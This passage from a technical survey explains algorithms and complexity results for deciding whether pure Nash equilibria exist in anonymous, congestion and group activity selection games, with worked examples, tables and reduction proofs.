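Both games always have a pure equilibrium, because a single player can choose her lowest-cost strategy. Harks and colleagues also determine which costs guarantee an equilibrium for any number of players and any sets of strategies. The cost of a resource may depend in any way on its own load, but it must rise or fall linearly with the load of every other resource. An extra user of r must also change the cost of s by as much as an extra user of s changes the cost of r. These games always have a pure equilibrium, yet checking whether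 a particular profile is one remains coNP-complete.

For other costs, deciding existence is Σ₂-complete, one level above NP. Problems at this level involve deciding whether there is a choice for which every possible reply fails. Harks and colleagues prove this for two players who travel through a network, even when all costs are linear and each road's cost depends on the load of at most one road.

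Their reduction divides the variables of a formula between the two players. The question is whether player 1 can set her variables so that player 2 cannot make the formula true, however she sets hers. Each player either enters a part of the network where her path sets her variables, or stays out:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Their costs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | 2, at least 0 | Player 1 goes out, for ½ |
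| Out | In | ½, at least 2 | Player 2 goes out, for 1 |
| Out | Out | ½, 1 | Player 1 goes in, for 0 |
| In | Out | 0, 1 | Player 2 goes in, for 0, if she can make the formula true |

Only the last row can be an equilibrium. Player 2 would like to go in, but her cost of doing so is zero only if she can make the formula true without contradicting herself or player 1. Otherwise it is more than 1. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when player 1 has a setting for which player 2 cannot make the formula true without such a contradiction.

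Harks and colleagues point out that standard tools for NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability solvers and integer programming, are therefore unlikely to solve large cases. The difficulty comes from combining long strategies with costs that depend on one another. If every strategy is a single resource, a player can try her alternatives one by one, and the existence question is back in NP.

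## A fixed number of strategies: search the load vectors, not the profiles

In the NP-complete cases of anonymous games, either the number of strategies grows with the number of players, or the number of players is written in binary. If the number of strategies p is fixed and the input lists the players one by one, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a pure equilibrium exists. This holds even if the players have different payoff functions and payoffs rise or fall with the loads in any way.

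With 20 players and three strategies, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 profiles but only 231 load vectors. Each load vector corresponds to a row of 20 stars and two bars, where the bars divide the stars into three groups. The bars take two of the 22 positions, which can be chosen in 231 ways. In general, a game with n players and p strategies has C(n + p − 1, p − 1) load vectors, which is at most (n + 1)^(p − 1). The payoff tables are also small. Each player has one payoff for each of her strategies and each way of dividing the other 19 players among the strategies, which makes 12,600 payoffs in total.

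Brandt and colleagues point out that short tables alone do not make the problem easy. The load vector (7, 7, 6) covers 133,024,320 profiles, and there may be only one equilibrium among them. The algorithm therefore needs a way to test all profiles with the same loads at once.

### The algorithm

Suppose the loads are x. A player who uses strategy a sees the other players' loads, which are x with one user of a removed. If she moves to b, the load of a falls by one and the load of b rises by one. Strategy a is *acceptable* to player i at x if at least one player uses it and

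uᵢ(a, x − eₐ) ≥ uᵢ(b, x − eₐ) for every strategy b.

Here uᵢ(b, y) is her payoff from b when the other players' loads are y, and x − eₐ is x with the load of a lowered by one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a load vector x that has not come up yet. If none is left, the game has no pure equilibrium.
2. List each player's acceptable strategies at x. If some player has none, return to step 1.
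3. Build a flow network with a link of capacity 1 from a source to each player, a link of capacity 1 from each player to each of her acceptable strategies, and a link of capacity xₐ from each strategy a to a sink.
4. Check whether n units can flow from the source to the sink. If they can, give each player the strategy that her unit passes through and stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The capacities are whole numbers, so if n units can flow, they can flow without splitting any player's unit. A standard method places the players one at a time. If all of a player's acceptable strategies are full, the method searches for a chain of moves that frees a place in one of them, with each moved player going to another strategy acceptable to that player.

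To see that the algorithm is correct, first suppose it finds a flow of n units. The loads add up to n, so each strategy a receives exactly xₐ players and the resulting profile has loads x. Each player's strategy is acceptable at x, so none can gain by switching, and the profile is a pure equilibrium. Conversely, suppose the game has a pure equilibrium with loads x. Every player's strategy is acceptable to her at x, because otherwise she would switch. Sending each player's unit through her equilibrium strategy therefore gives a flow of n units. The algorithm finds a flow of n units when it reaches x, unless it has already found an equilibrium at another load vector.

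The proof depends on adjusting the loads for the player's own move. In the game with three drivers and two roads, suppose two drivers are on A, at a cost of 4 each, and one is on B, at a cost of 3. A driver who moved from A to B would raise B's cost to 4, so neither driver on A gains by moving. An algorithm that used B's current cost of 3 instead would count the move as an improvement, and this error would make it miss all six of the game's equilibria.

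For 20 players and three strategies, step 2 takes at most 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 comparisons per load vector, or 27,720 across all load vectors. Each flow test takes at most about n²p steps, so for fixed p the total grows roughly like n^(p + 1). The problem is therefore in XP for the parameter p.

### Four players and three strategies

Ann, Bea, Cleo and Dan each choose A, B or C. The table gives their payoffs when the strategy has one, two, three or four users, including the player:

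| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8, 7, 6, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Bea | 8, 4, 3, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Cleo | 6, 6, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Dan | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 3, 2, 1 |

Dan likes company on A, so Milchtaich's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium. The game has 81 profiles and 15 load vectors.

Take the load vector (1, 2, 1), with one player on A, two on B and one on C. A player who moves to A, B or C would be its second, third or second user. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the player's payoff if she stays on that strategy, and the second is the best she could get by leaving it:

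| Loads (1, 2, 1) | On A | On B | On C | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8, 2 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | A |
| Bea | 8, 3 | 5, 4 | 2, 4 | A, B |
| Cleo | 6, 3 | 4, 6 | 3, 6 | A |
| Dan | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 6, 4 | C |

Every player has an acceptable strategy, but Ann and Cleo both accept only A, which has room for only one player. At most three units can flow, so no profile with these loads is an equilibrium.

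Now take (2, 1, 1). A player who moves to A would be its third user, and one who moves to B or C would be its second:

| Loads (2, 1, 1) | On A | On B | On C | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7, 3 | 4, 6 | 3, 6 | A |
| Bea | 4, 5 | 7, 3 | 2, 5 | B |
| Cleo | 6, 4 | 5, 2 | 3, 4 | A, B |
| Dan | 4, 3 | 2, 5 | 6, 5 | A, C |

Suppose the algorithm places Ann on A, Bea on B and Dan on A. Both of Cleo's acceptable strategies are then full. Dan also accepts C, so the algorithm moves him there and puts Cleo on A. The flow now carries all four units, and the profile is a pure equilibrium with payoffs 7, 7, 6 and 6.

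This is the only assignment that works. Bea must have B, so Cleo must have A. Ann is also on A, which fills it, so Dan must have C. Therefore only one of the twelve profiles with loads (2, 1, 1) is an equilibrium.

At each of the other 13 load vectors, at least one player has no acceptable strategy. Ann has none at the six vectors where A is empty or everyone is on it. Dan has none at (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2), (1, 0, 3), (2, 2, 0) or (3, 1, 0), and Bea has none at (2, 0, 2) or (3, 0, 1). The game therefore has exactly one pure equilibrium.

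### Counting players with the same options

The flow network has a node for every player, but players with the same set of acceptable strategies are interchangeable. Brandt and colleagues therefore group players by these sets. With three strategies, there are only seven non-empty sets, regardless of the number of players.

For each set C, let w(C) be the number of players for whom C is exactly the set of acceptable strategies. The test asks whether there are non-negative whole numbers w(C, a), one for each set C and each strategy a in C, such that

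- for each set C, the numbers w(C, a) add up to w(C);
- for each strategy a, the numbers w(C, a) add up to the load xₐ.

Here w(C, a) is the number of players with the set C who should use strategy a. If such numbers exist, we can assign the players in each group in any way that matches them, because everyone in the group accepts the same strategies.

A theorem of Philip Hall on matchings turns this into a short list of inequalities. An assignment exists exactly when, for every set S of strategies, the number of players whose acceptable strategies all lie in S is at most the total load of S. At (1, 2, 1) this fails for S = {A}, because two players accept only A and its load is 1. At (2, 1, 1) the inequalities hold:

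| Set S | Players who accept only strategies in S | Total load of S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (Ann) | 2 |
| B | 1 (Bea) | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 3 (Ann, Bea, Cleo) | 3 |
| A, C | 2 (Ann, Dan) | 3 |
| B, C | 1 (Bea) | 2 |
| A, B, C | 4 (all) | 4 |

The inequality for the empty set also rules out load vectors that leave some player with no acceptable strategy. For fixed p, the number of inequalities is constant, so at a given load vector only the work of finding and counting the players in each group grows with n.

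### How much easier than polynomial time?

Brandt and colleagues use this test to show that the problem is far easier than the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. They measure difficulty by the kind of logical circuit that can solve a problem. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output. If the depth stays the same as the input grows, a machine with enough parallel parts could in principle solve large cases in the same number of rounds as small ones.

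AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where the AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. These circuits cannot count well enough to decide whether most of a long string of 0s and 1s are 1s. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output "true" when more than a given number of their inputs are true. Every problem in TC0 can be solved with logarithmic memory, and hence in polynomial time.

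Brandt and colleagues prove that deciding whether an anonymous game with a fixed number of strategies has a pure Nash equilibrium is TC0-complete, meaning it is in TC0 and as hard as any problem there. Their circuit has a separate part for each load vector. Each part finds the players' acceptable strategies, uses threshold gates to count the players in each group, and checks the inequalities. A final OR gate outputs "true" if any part succeeds. This assumes that a constant-depth circuit can find a payoff, as it can when the payoffs are in a table.

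The hardness proof turns a counting problem into a game with two strategies, 0 and 1. The problem is to decide whether a string has exactly ℓ digits equal to 1. Each digit becomes a player whose type is that digit, and the game has one extra player of each type. A player's payoff depends on her type and on how many players choose strategy 1.

For the string 101 and ℓ = 2, there are five players, three of type 1 and two of type 0, with these payoffs:

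| Players on strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff to type 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A profile can be an equilibrium only if exactly three players use strategy 1. With any other number, one of the types has a payoff of 0, and each player of that type would gain by switching, because any change in the number raises her payoff. With three, a type-0 player on strategy 1 would gain by leaving, since her payoff when two players use it is 2. A type-1 player on strategy 0 would gain by joining, since her payoff when four players use strategy 1 is 2. So in an equilibrium, the players on strategy 1 are exactly those of type 1. There must therefore be three players of type 1, which means the original string has two 1s. The proof needs only two payoff functions and three different payoffs.

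If all players have the same payoff function, the problem is in AC0 and so strictly easier. Swapping two players' strategies then doesn't change whether a profile is an equilibrium, so either all profiles with given loads are equilibria or none are. The algorithm only has to check that every strategy in use is acceptable, without counting or assigning players. With three strategies, this takes at most six comparisons per load vector, or at most 1,386 in total for 20 players. If all players also receive the same payoff as each other in every profile, even finding the best equilibrium is in AC0, because any profile with the highest payoff in the table is a best equilibrium.

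### Finding the best equilibrium

The same search can find the best pure equilibrium when players have different costs or payoffs, because fixing the loads determines each player's cost for each strategy. Chakrabarty, Mehta and colleagues (2005), in *Fairness and Optimality in Congestion Games*, use this to find the profile with the lowest total cost in single-choice games with a fixed number of resources. For each load vector, they weight each link between a player and a resource by that player's cost, then find the minimum-cost assignment that matches the loads.

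Their profile need not be an equilibrium. To find the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, the algorithm can keep only the links to acceptable strategies, which restricts the search to equilibria, and take the lowest-cost assignment over all load vectors. To minimise the highest individual cost instead, it can also try each possible cost as a limit and remove every link that exceeds it. There are at most n²p costs to try.

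Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that if the number of resources can grow, it is NP-hard even to find a profile whose total cost is within some fixed factor of the lowest. Costs in their games never fall as the load rises, so Milchtaich's method still finds an equilibrium quickly.

### When players notice more, or less, than the loads

Players sometimes care about who is present as well as how many. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, give the example of choosing whether to attend a conference, where a player may care separately about the numbers of students and colleagues attending. The search can handle a fixed number of such types by using a separate load vector for each. The number of types multiplies the exponent of the running time. With ten students, ten colleagues and three strategies, each group has 66 load vectors, so there are 66²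 = 4,356 combinations to test, compared with 231 load vectors if all twenty players were of one type.

Brandt and colleagues study games in which a payoff depends only on whether each load reaches certain thresholds, for instance whether anybody else uses a strategy, rather than on the exact loads. If the number of thresholds is fixed, deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists takes polynomial time even when the number of strategies grows in proportion to log n.

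In this case the algorithm searches ranges of loads instead of exact loads. Suppose 20 players have ten strategies and notice only whether others use each one. The algorithm must distinguish a load of 1 from a load of 2 or more, because a lone user leaves her strategy empty when she moves. Each load is therefore 0, 1 or at least 2, which gives at most 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, compared with 10,015,005 exact load vectors. For each combination, the flow network sets a minimum and a maximum number of players on each strategy.

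In some games, the payoff from a strategy depends on the loads of only a few others. An action graph links each strategy to those whose loads affect its payoff. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Action Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2007) shows that when all players are identical and this graph has bounded treewidth, the existence of a pure Nash equilibrium can be decided in polynomial time. The algorithm builds equilibria of the whole game from equilibria of smaller games on parts of the graph.

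### Why the search does not settle mixed equilibria

If players may randomise, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is harder. A load-vector search can still find an approximate equilibrium. For games with two strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou round each player's probability of choosing the second strategy to a multiple of 1/k. They show that suitable rounding changes the probabilities of the possible loads by a total of about 1/√k, regardless of the number of players. Each of the k + 1 allowed probabilities then becomes a pure strategy in a new game, whose load vectors can be searched for an approximate equilibrium of the original. To ensure that no player can gain more than ε, k must be about 1/ε², and k appears in the exponent of the running time.

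They also show that an approximate *pure* equilibrium always exists if payoffs change slowly with the loads. Suppose a payoff changes by at most λ for each unit of total change in the loads. Then there is a pure profile in which every player's payoff is within a constant times p²λ of the best she could get by switching strategies, and an algorithm finds it in time linear in the size of the payoff tables. λ may be very small when there are many players. For example, it is at most 1/n if payoffs are linear in the loads.

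Exact or very accurate mixed equilibria appear hard to find even with two or three strategies. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) proves that, if a standard conjecture about the class PPAD holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a mixed profile in three-strategy games where no player can gain more than 1/n by deviating. With only two strategies, the problem is PPAD-complete when the permitted gain is exponentially small. Finding an exact mixed equilibrium with three strategies is as hard as finding one in an arbitrary game.

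When players mix, the vector of expected loads no longer determines a player's expected payoff. Suppose two opponents each choose A with probability ½. The expected load on A is 1, and the chance that both choose it is ¼. If instead one always chooses A and the other never does, the expected load is still 1, but the chance that both choose it is zero. An anonymous payoff that rewards a load of 2 therefore depends on the opponents' individual probabilities. Liu uses such payoffs to encode hard problems. This encoding does not work with pure profiles, because every player's probability is 0 or 1.

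### Strategies that use several resources

The search also works for congestion games with player-specific costs in which a strategy is a set of resources. Ackermann and Skopalik use it to decide whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists in road networks with a fixed number of roads, m, but they prove that the problem is NP-complete for two players when the network can be arbitrarily large.

A network with m roads has at most 2^m paths, counting a path and its reverse as one, because no two paths use the same set of roads. The algorithm goes through every combination of how many of the n players take each path. These numbers determine the load on every road. A path is acceptable to a player if it connects her origin and destination and she would not do better by switching to another path that does. If she switches, the load falls by one on roads only in her old path, rises by one on roads only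 in her new path, and stays the same on roads in both. A flow test like the one for anonymous games then decides whether the players can be assigned to acceptable paths in the required numbers.

Ackermann and Skopalik count at most about n^(2^m) divisions of the players, and testing each one takes time polynomial in n and 2^m. For fixed m the total time is polynomial in n, but the exponent 2^m, which bounds the number of paths, is 8 for three roads, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Many networks have far fewer useful paths. The Wheatstone network has five roads but only three routes from its origin to its destination, so 20 players who all make that trip can divide among the routes in only 231 ways.

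Searching the loads on the roads would be quicker, since there are at most (n + 1)^m combinations, and it is enough to find an equilibrium when costs are common. With player-specific costs, road loads leave out information that the flow test needs. Suppose two players each travel from S to X on road a or b, and then from X to T on road c or d. If every road has one user, the players may be on the paths ac and bd, or on ad and bc. The road loads are the same in both cases, but the players may accept only one of these pairs of paths. Assigning players to paths to match several road loads at once is no longer a simple bipartite flow problem.

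The difference is large even in small games. In the earlier example with ten players and four resources, there are at most 14,641 load vectors, but the players can divide among the 15 strategies in 1,961,256 ways.

The method rests on four assumptions:

- All players have the same weight, so the number of players on each path determines the loads.
- A player's cost depends on her own path and the loads, but not on who the other users are.
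- The total number of different strategies in the game is fixed, as it is when m is fixed.
- The input lists the players one by one, and an algorithm can compute each cost in polynomial time.

Ackermann and Skopalik state their theorem for costs that never fall as the load rises, but their proof also works without this condition. The players may have different origins and destinations, and the roads may be one-way or two-way. The strategies need not be paths, since the same argument works for any sets of resources.

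The third assumption is stronger than assuming that each player has a fixed number of strategies. In the earlier case of 1,000 machines where each job can run on only two of them, the search would have to go through load vectors with 1,000 entries, even though p is 2.

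## Can the number of strategies be removed from the exponent?

The load-vector search shows that the problem is in XP for the number of strategies p, but not that it is in FPT, because the power of n in the search's running time grows with p. With 1,000 players, there are 501,501 load vectors for three strategies and about 3 × 10^21 for ten.

Whether an FPT algorithm can exist depends partly on how the input describes the payoffs. A table with an entry for every division of the players among the strategies has a length of about n^(p − 1) or more, so the search is already polynomial in the length of the table. The question therefore matters only for shorter descriptions. Single-choice games have one, because a player's payoff from a resource depends only on that resource's load, so nm numbers describe her preferences completely.

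### Activities and group sizes

Much of the work on this question concerns group activity selection, a problem Andreas Darmann and colleagues introduced in 2012. Each player joins one of m activities or stays at home. She cares only about which activity she joins and how many people join it. At a workshop, for instance, someone may want to go on the hike if at most six people go, but play football only if there are exactly ten players.

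An assignment is Nash stable if nobody would rather stay at home or join another group, given that joining would make that group one member larger. Staying at home works like a resource whose cost doesn't depend on how many people choose it, so a Nash stable assignment is a pure equilibrium of a single-choice game with m + 1 resources. A person's preference for a group may rise and fall with its size in any way, so Milchtaich's existence theorem does not apply.

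Even a game with one activity and two players may have no stable outcome. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (Igarashi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2017) gives an example called the "stalker game", in which one player wants to do the activity alone and the other wants to do it only with the first player. Like Ann and Bea in the game with two rooms, they never settle.

*On Parameterized Complexity of Group Activity Selection Problems on Social Networks* (Igarashi, Bredereck and Elkind, 2017) uses a flow test for each of the (n + 1)^m combinations of group sizes, which puts the problem in XP for the parameter m. It also proves that the problem is W[1]-hard for m, so an FPT algorithm is unlikely.

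### Encoding a clique in group sizes

Their proof starts from the problem of finding k nodes that are all linked to one another in a network where every node has the same number of links. The proof builds a game with k node activities, k(k − 1)/2 link activities and one extra activity, so m = 1 + k(k + 1)/2. For k = 3 there are seven activities, however large the network is.

The group sizes encode the choice of nodes and links. Each node v has its own number α(v), and these numbers are far apart. A node activity with α(v) participants represents the choice of v. Each link also has its own number, which works the same way for link activities. The players are:

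- For each node v, a node player and a set of dummy players. They accept any node activity with between α(v) and α(v) + k + 1 participants.
- For each link, two link players, one for each end. The link player for end v accepts everything that v's node player accepts, and also any link activity whose size is exactly the link's number.
- For each link, a set of dummy players who accept only link activities of that size.
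- Two players who play the stalker game on any empty node activity.
- Two players who play the stalker game on the extra activity, and a stabiliser whose presence there satisfies them both. The stabiliser would rather join a node activity that has slightly more participants than some node's number.

In an equilibrium, every node activity must be in use, because otherwise the first two stalker-game players would never settle. The size of each node activity must be exactly α(v) for some node v. If it were slightly larger, the stabiliser would leave the extra activity to join that node activity, and the other stalker game would start again.

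The number of dummies is such that α(v) + k − 1 players would accept this activity, k − 1 more than it holds. None of them can be at home, since they would accept the activity even with one more participant. The k − 1 players left over must therefore be link players, because only link players have another activity they can join. Across the k chosen nodes, k(k − 1) link players need places in the link activities. There are k(k − 1)/2 of these activities, and each has room for only two link players, who must belong to the same link. These players therefore fill every place, and both ends of each selected link are among the chosen nodes. The k chosen nodes thus have k(k − 1)/2 links among them, so they are all linked to one another.

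For example, suppose the graph is two triangles joined by three links, so it has six nodes and nine links, and k = 3. The node numbers are 11, 17, 23, 29, 35 and 41, the link numbers are the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and the game has 254 players. If the first three nodes form one of the triangles, there is an equilibrium with 11, 17 and 23 players in the node activities. The group of 11 consists of the first node's player, her nine dummies and the link player for the link that leaves the triangle. Her other two link players are in link activities.

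The reduction needs preferences that differ between players and do not always fall as the group grows. If either feature is missing, a single-choice game always has a pure equilibrium, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time for any m. The payoffs can otherwise be very simple. Almost every player in the construction distinguishes only three levels: a group she accepts, staying at home, and a group she does not accept. Eduard Eiben, Robert Ganian and Sebastian Ordyniak proved in 2018 that the problem is W[1]-hard for m even if every player distinguishes only these three levels. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (2022) uses this result as the starting point for another hardness proof.

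The exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, implies that the exponent for finding k linked nodes must grow at least in proportion to k. Since m is about k²/2 in the reduction, the hypothesis implies only that the exponent for group activity selection must grow at least in proportion to √m, so hardness for m does not rule out an exponent smaller than m.

The difficulty similarly depends on the shape of the payoffs in *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026). Players occupy offices, at most one to an office, and care only about how many neighbouring offices are occupied. If everyone's payoff rises with this number, or everyone's falls, improving moves to empty offices lead to a stable arrangement in polynomial time. If each player accepts some numbers of neighbours and rejects others, deciding whether a stable arrangement exists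 is NP-complete.

### When groups must be connected

An FPT algorithm parameterized by m does exist for a variant in which the players form a social network without cycles. In this variant, each activity can have only one group, whose members must be connected in the network, and a player can join a group only if she is linked to one of its members.

The algorithm of Igarashi and colleagues works from the ends of the network's branches towards a chosen root. When it reaches a player, any group that has members below her but does not include her lies entirely within one branch. So for each branch, the algorithm records only the set of activities in use and some information about the group at the top of the branch. There are 2^m possible sets of activities, so m affects the running time but not the exponent of n.

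Sushmita Gupta and colleagues extended this to social networks of bounded treewidth. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete in arbitrary networks, even with one activity, because a network may have exponentially many connected groups of a given size.

### Few types of player

Large groups of players may have identical preferences. Ganian, Ordyniak and Rahul (2018), in *Group Activity Selection with Few Agent Types*, use the number of different types of player, t, as a parameter. Together with earlier work, their results give the following picture, in which every W[1]-hard case is also in XP:

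| Parameter | Players only accept or reject groups | Players rank all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, m | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Players, n | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Types, t | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Types and activities, t + m | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Players and activities, n + m | FPT | FPT |

The FPT algorithm for t + m relies on exchanges that leave all group sizes unchanged. Suppose the hike has three players of type X and two of type Y, while football has four of type X and five of type Y. If two Ys move from the hike to football and two Xs move the other way, the groups still have five and nine members. Everyone is still in a group that her type accepts, but the hike no longer has any Ys.

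A type and an activity are linked if some player of that type takes part in the activity. Exchanges like this one can remove a link from any cycle, so if a stable assignment exists, so does one without cycles. The number of cycle-free patterns depends only on t and m, and the algorithm tries them all, along with every choice of which types have members at home.

For each pattern, the algorithm must assign a number of players to each link. The numbers on an activity's links must add up to a size that all the types present accept and that would not attract anyone who stays home. The numbers on a type's links must add up to the number of its members who take part. Since the pattern has no cycles, the algorithm can work inwards from its ends, recording which numbers are possible on each link. This takes polynomial time when the input lists the players one by one.

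The method fails when players rank all the groups, because the sizes that are stable for one activity then depend on the sizes of the others. Ganian and colleagues use this dependence to encode the problem of finding linked nodes, this time choosing one node from each of k sets. As in the other reduction, group sizes represent nodes and links. For each set, two special players are in the node activity, and both compare it with the link activities. One moves if a selected link ends at a later node than the chosen one, and the other moves if a selected link ends at an earlier node. Both stay only if every selected link for that set ends at the chosen node. The construction needs only 2k + 1 types.

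The problem is W[1]-hard with t alone as the parameter, even if players only accept or reject groups. In the proof, each activity must have a group whose size comes from a given list, and only one type accepts each size on the list. The sizes assigned to each type must add up to the number of players of that type. A stable assignment therefore solves a problem of choosing one number from each of many lists to meet several required totals at once.

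The problem is nevertheless in XP for t, for any preferences and any number of activities. For each type, the algorithm tries every possibility for the least-liked option, either a group or staying home, that has a member of that type. With these options fixed, it can check the other activities one by one. A player in her type's least-liked option must not prefer to join the activity, and a player already in the activity must not prefer to switch to her own type's least-liked option.

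The algorithm then goes through the activities and records how many players of each type it has placed so far. For two types with 50 players each, there are only 51² = 2,601 combinations to record at each step. With 30 activities and the option of staying at home, the same game has more than 10^29 load vectors.

### Common costs as an integer program

When costs are common and never fall as the load rises, there is an FPT algorithm parameterised by m, even if strategies are sets of resources. It finds a profile that minimises Rosenthal's potential by solving an integer program whose number of variables depends only on m.

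With m resources there are at most 2^m − 1 non-empty strategies. Players who can choose from the same list of strategies are interchangeable, and the number of possible lists also depends only on m. Let y(T, S) be the number of players with list T who use strategy S. For each T, these numbers must add up to the number of players with that list. The load xᵣ is the sum of y(T, S) over all lists T and all strategies S that contain r. The potential is

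Σ Fᵣ(xᵣ), where Fᵣ(x) = dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(x).

Each extra user adds dᵣ(x + 1) to Fᵣ(x), and these additions never get smaller, so Fᵣ is convex. We can therefore express it with linear inequalities. Introduce a variable zᵣ for each resource, require

zᵣ ≥ Fᵣ(j) + dᵣ(j + 1) · (xᵣ − j) for every j from 0 to n − 1,

and minimise the sum of the zᵣ. Each inequality describes a straight line that touches Fᵣ and never goes above it at a whole-number load. At load xᵣ, the highest of these lines equals Fᵣ(xᵣ), so this is also the smallest value that zᵣ can take.

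In the game with three drivers and two roads, the delay on road A is 1, 4 or 6 with one, two or three cars, so F_A is 1, 5 or 11. The inequalities for A are z_A ≥ x_A, z_A ≥ 4x_A − 3 and z_A ≥ 6x_A − 7. With two cars on A, the right-hand sides are 2, 5 and 5, so the smallest possible z_A is 5. Road B adds 3 with one car, which gives the potential of 8 found earlier.

Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that an integer linear program with N variables can be solved in time f(N) times a fixed power of the input length. Since N depends only on m, finding a pure equilibrium in these games is FPT for m. However, the running time grows very steeply with m. Three resources allow up to 127 lists and 448 variables y(T, S), while five allow more than 30 billion variables, although only lists that occur in the game need variables. For many games, the earlier method of making improving moves, with its bound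 of (n + 1)^m, will be more practical.

If costs fall with the load, the potential is no longer convex, and the lines can lie above Fᵣ instead of below it. The bound of (n + 1)^m moves still holds, so finding an equilibrium remains in XP. With player-specific costs there may be no potential to minimise, and the results on group activity selection make an FPT algorithm parameterised by m unlikely.

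### Writing the number of players in binary

If the input gives the number of players in binary, even three strategies allow exponentially many load vectors, so the load-vector search no longer takes polynomial time.

The integer program can handle this change. The number of players with each list appears only as a constant in the program. There are now too many inequalities to write out, but Lenstra's approach also works if an algorithm can find a violated inequality whenever there is one. Such an algorithm exists if Fᵣ is easy to compute, as it is when costs are given by polynomials.

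Ryan and colleagues study the corresponding question for symmetric games with a fixed number of strategies. If a logical circuit computes the payoffs, the answer for two strategies differs from the answer for three. With two strategies, the binary search described earlier finds an equilibrium in about log n rounds.

The NP-completeness proof for three or more strategies encodes circuit satisfiability in the number of players who use strategy 1. For a circuit with q inputs, the game has 2^q − 1 players. The load of strategy 1, written in binary with q digits, is a setting of the inputs. If this setting makes the output true, everyone gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. Otherwise the players are in a version of rock-paper-scissors:

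| Strategies in use | Payoffs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, −2 | From 3 to 1 or 2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, 1 | From 1 to 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1, 1 | From 2 to 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, −1 | From 3 to 1 |
| Only one | 0 | From 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1 |

A load vector is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the load of strategy 1 satisfies the circuit. The circuit "x and not y" gives a game with three players, and its only satisfying setting is 10, the binary form of 2. The equilibria are the profiles in which exactly two players use strategy 1. With 100 inputs, n has 100 binary digits, but strategy 1 has 2^100 possible loads.

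### Piecewise-linear payoffs

Circuits can describe payoffs that change arbitrarily from one load vector to the next. Ryan and colleagues show that if the payoffs are piecewise linear, deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists takes polynomial time for any fixed number of strategies. Payoffs are piecewise linear if linear inequalities divide the load vectors into regions and each strategy's payoff is a linear function of the loads within each region.

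Suppose a million players choose Left or Right, and each player's payoff is the number of players who make the same choice as her. Let x be the number on Left. A player on Left gains by switching if x is between 1 and 500,000, and a player on Right gains by switching if x is between 500,000 and 999,999. The only equilibria are therefore x = 0 and x = 1,000,000. Any set of linear inequalities that allows both of these points also allows the values between them, so the equilibrium conditions do not in general form one integer linear program with a fixed number of variables.

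Ryan and colleagues instead use a method developed by Alexander Barvinok, which represents a large set of whole-number points by a short formula. In this example, each load x becomes a power ξ^x, and the set of all loads from 0 to a million becomes

1 + ξ + ξ² + … + ξ^1,000,000 = (1 − ξ^1,000,001)/(1 − ξ).

The right-hand side is short, although it represents more than a million loads. With more strategies, the formula has one variable per strategy, and each power represents a load vector. Barvinok's algorithm finds a short formula for the whole-number points in any region bounded by linear inequalities, in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed.

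For each pair of strategies a and b, the algorithm finds the load vectors at which a player on a would gain by switching to b. It adds up the formulas for the different regions, which do not overlap. It then removes the resulting sets from the set of all load vectors. Simply subtracting their formulas would not be enough, because the sets for different pairs may overlap, as the two ranges do at 500,000. Barvinok and Kevin Woods showed how to combine a fixed number of overlapping sets in polynomial time, and the number of pairs is fixed here because p is fixed.

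The final formula represents exactly the equilibrium load vectors. An algorithm can use it to count them, find one, or list them all with polynomial delay between consecutive vectors. If payoffs are nonnegative, it can also find an equilibrium whose total payoff is at least 1 − ε times the highest of any equilibrium, in time polynomial in 1/ε. Finding the best equilibrium exactly is harder because the total payoff multiplies each load by a payoff that depends on the loads.

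The method extends to families of games, such as games that differ in the size of a toll. Adding the toll as another variable lets a designer search all the games at once for the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player.

A simpler algorithm suffices to decide only whether an equilibrium exists. It tries every combination of which strategies are in use and which regions the load vector is in before and after each possible switch. Once these are fixed, all the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in p loads, so Lenstra's method applies. If each payoff function has at most J regions, there are at most 2^p · J^(p²) cases. Deciding existence is therefore FPT for p and J together, even with n in binary.

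### Many strategies with few connections

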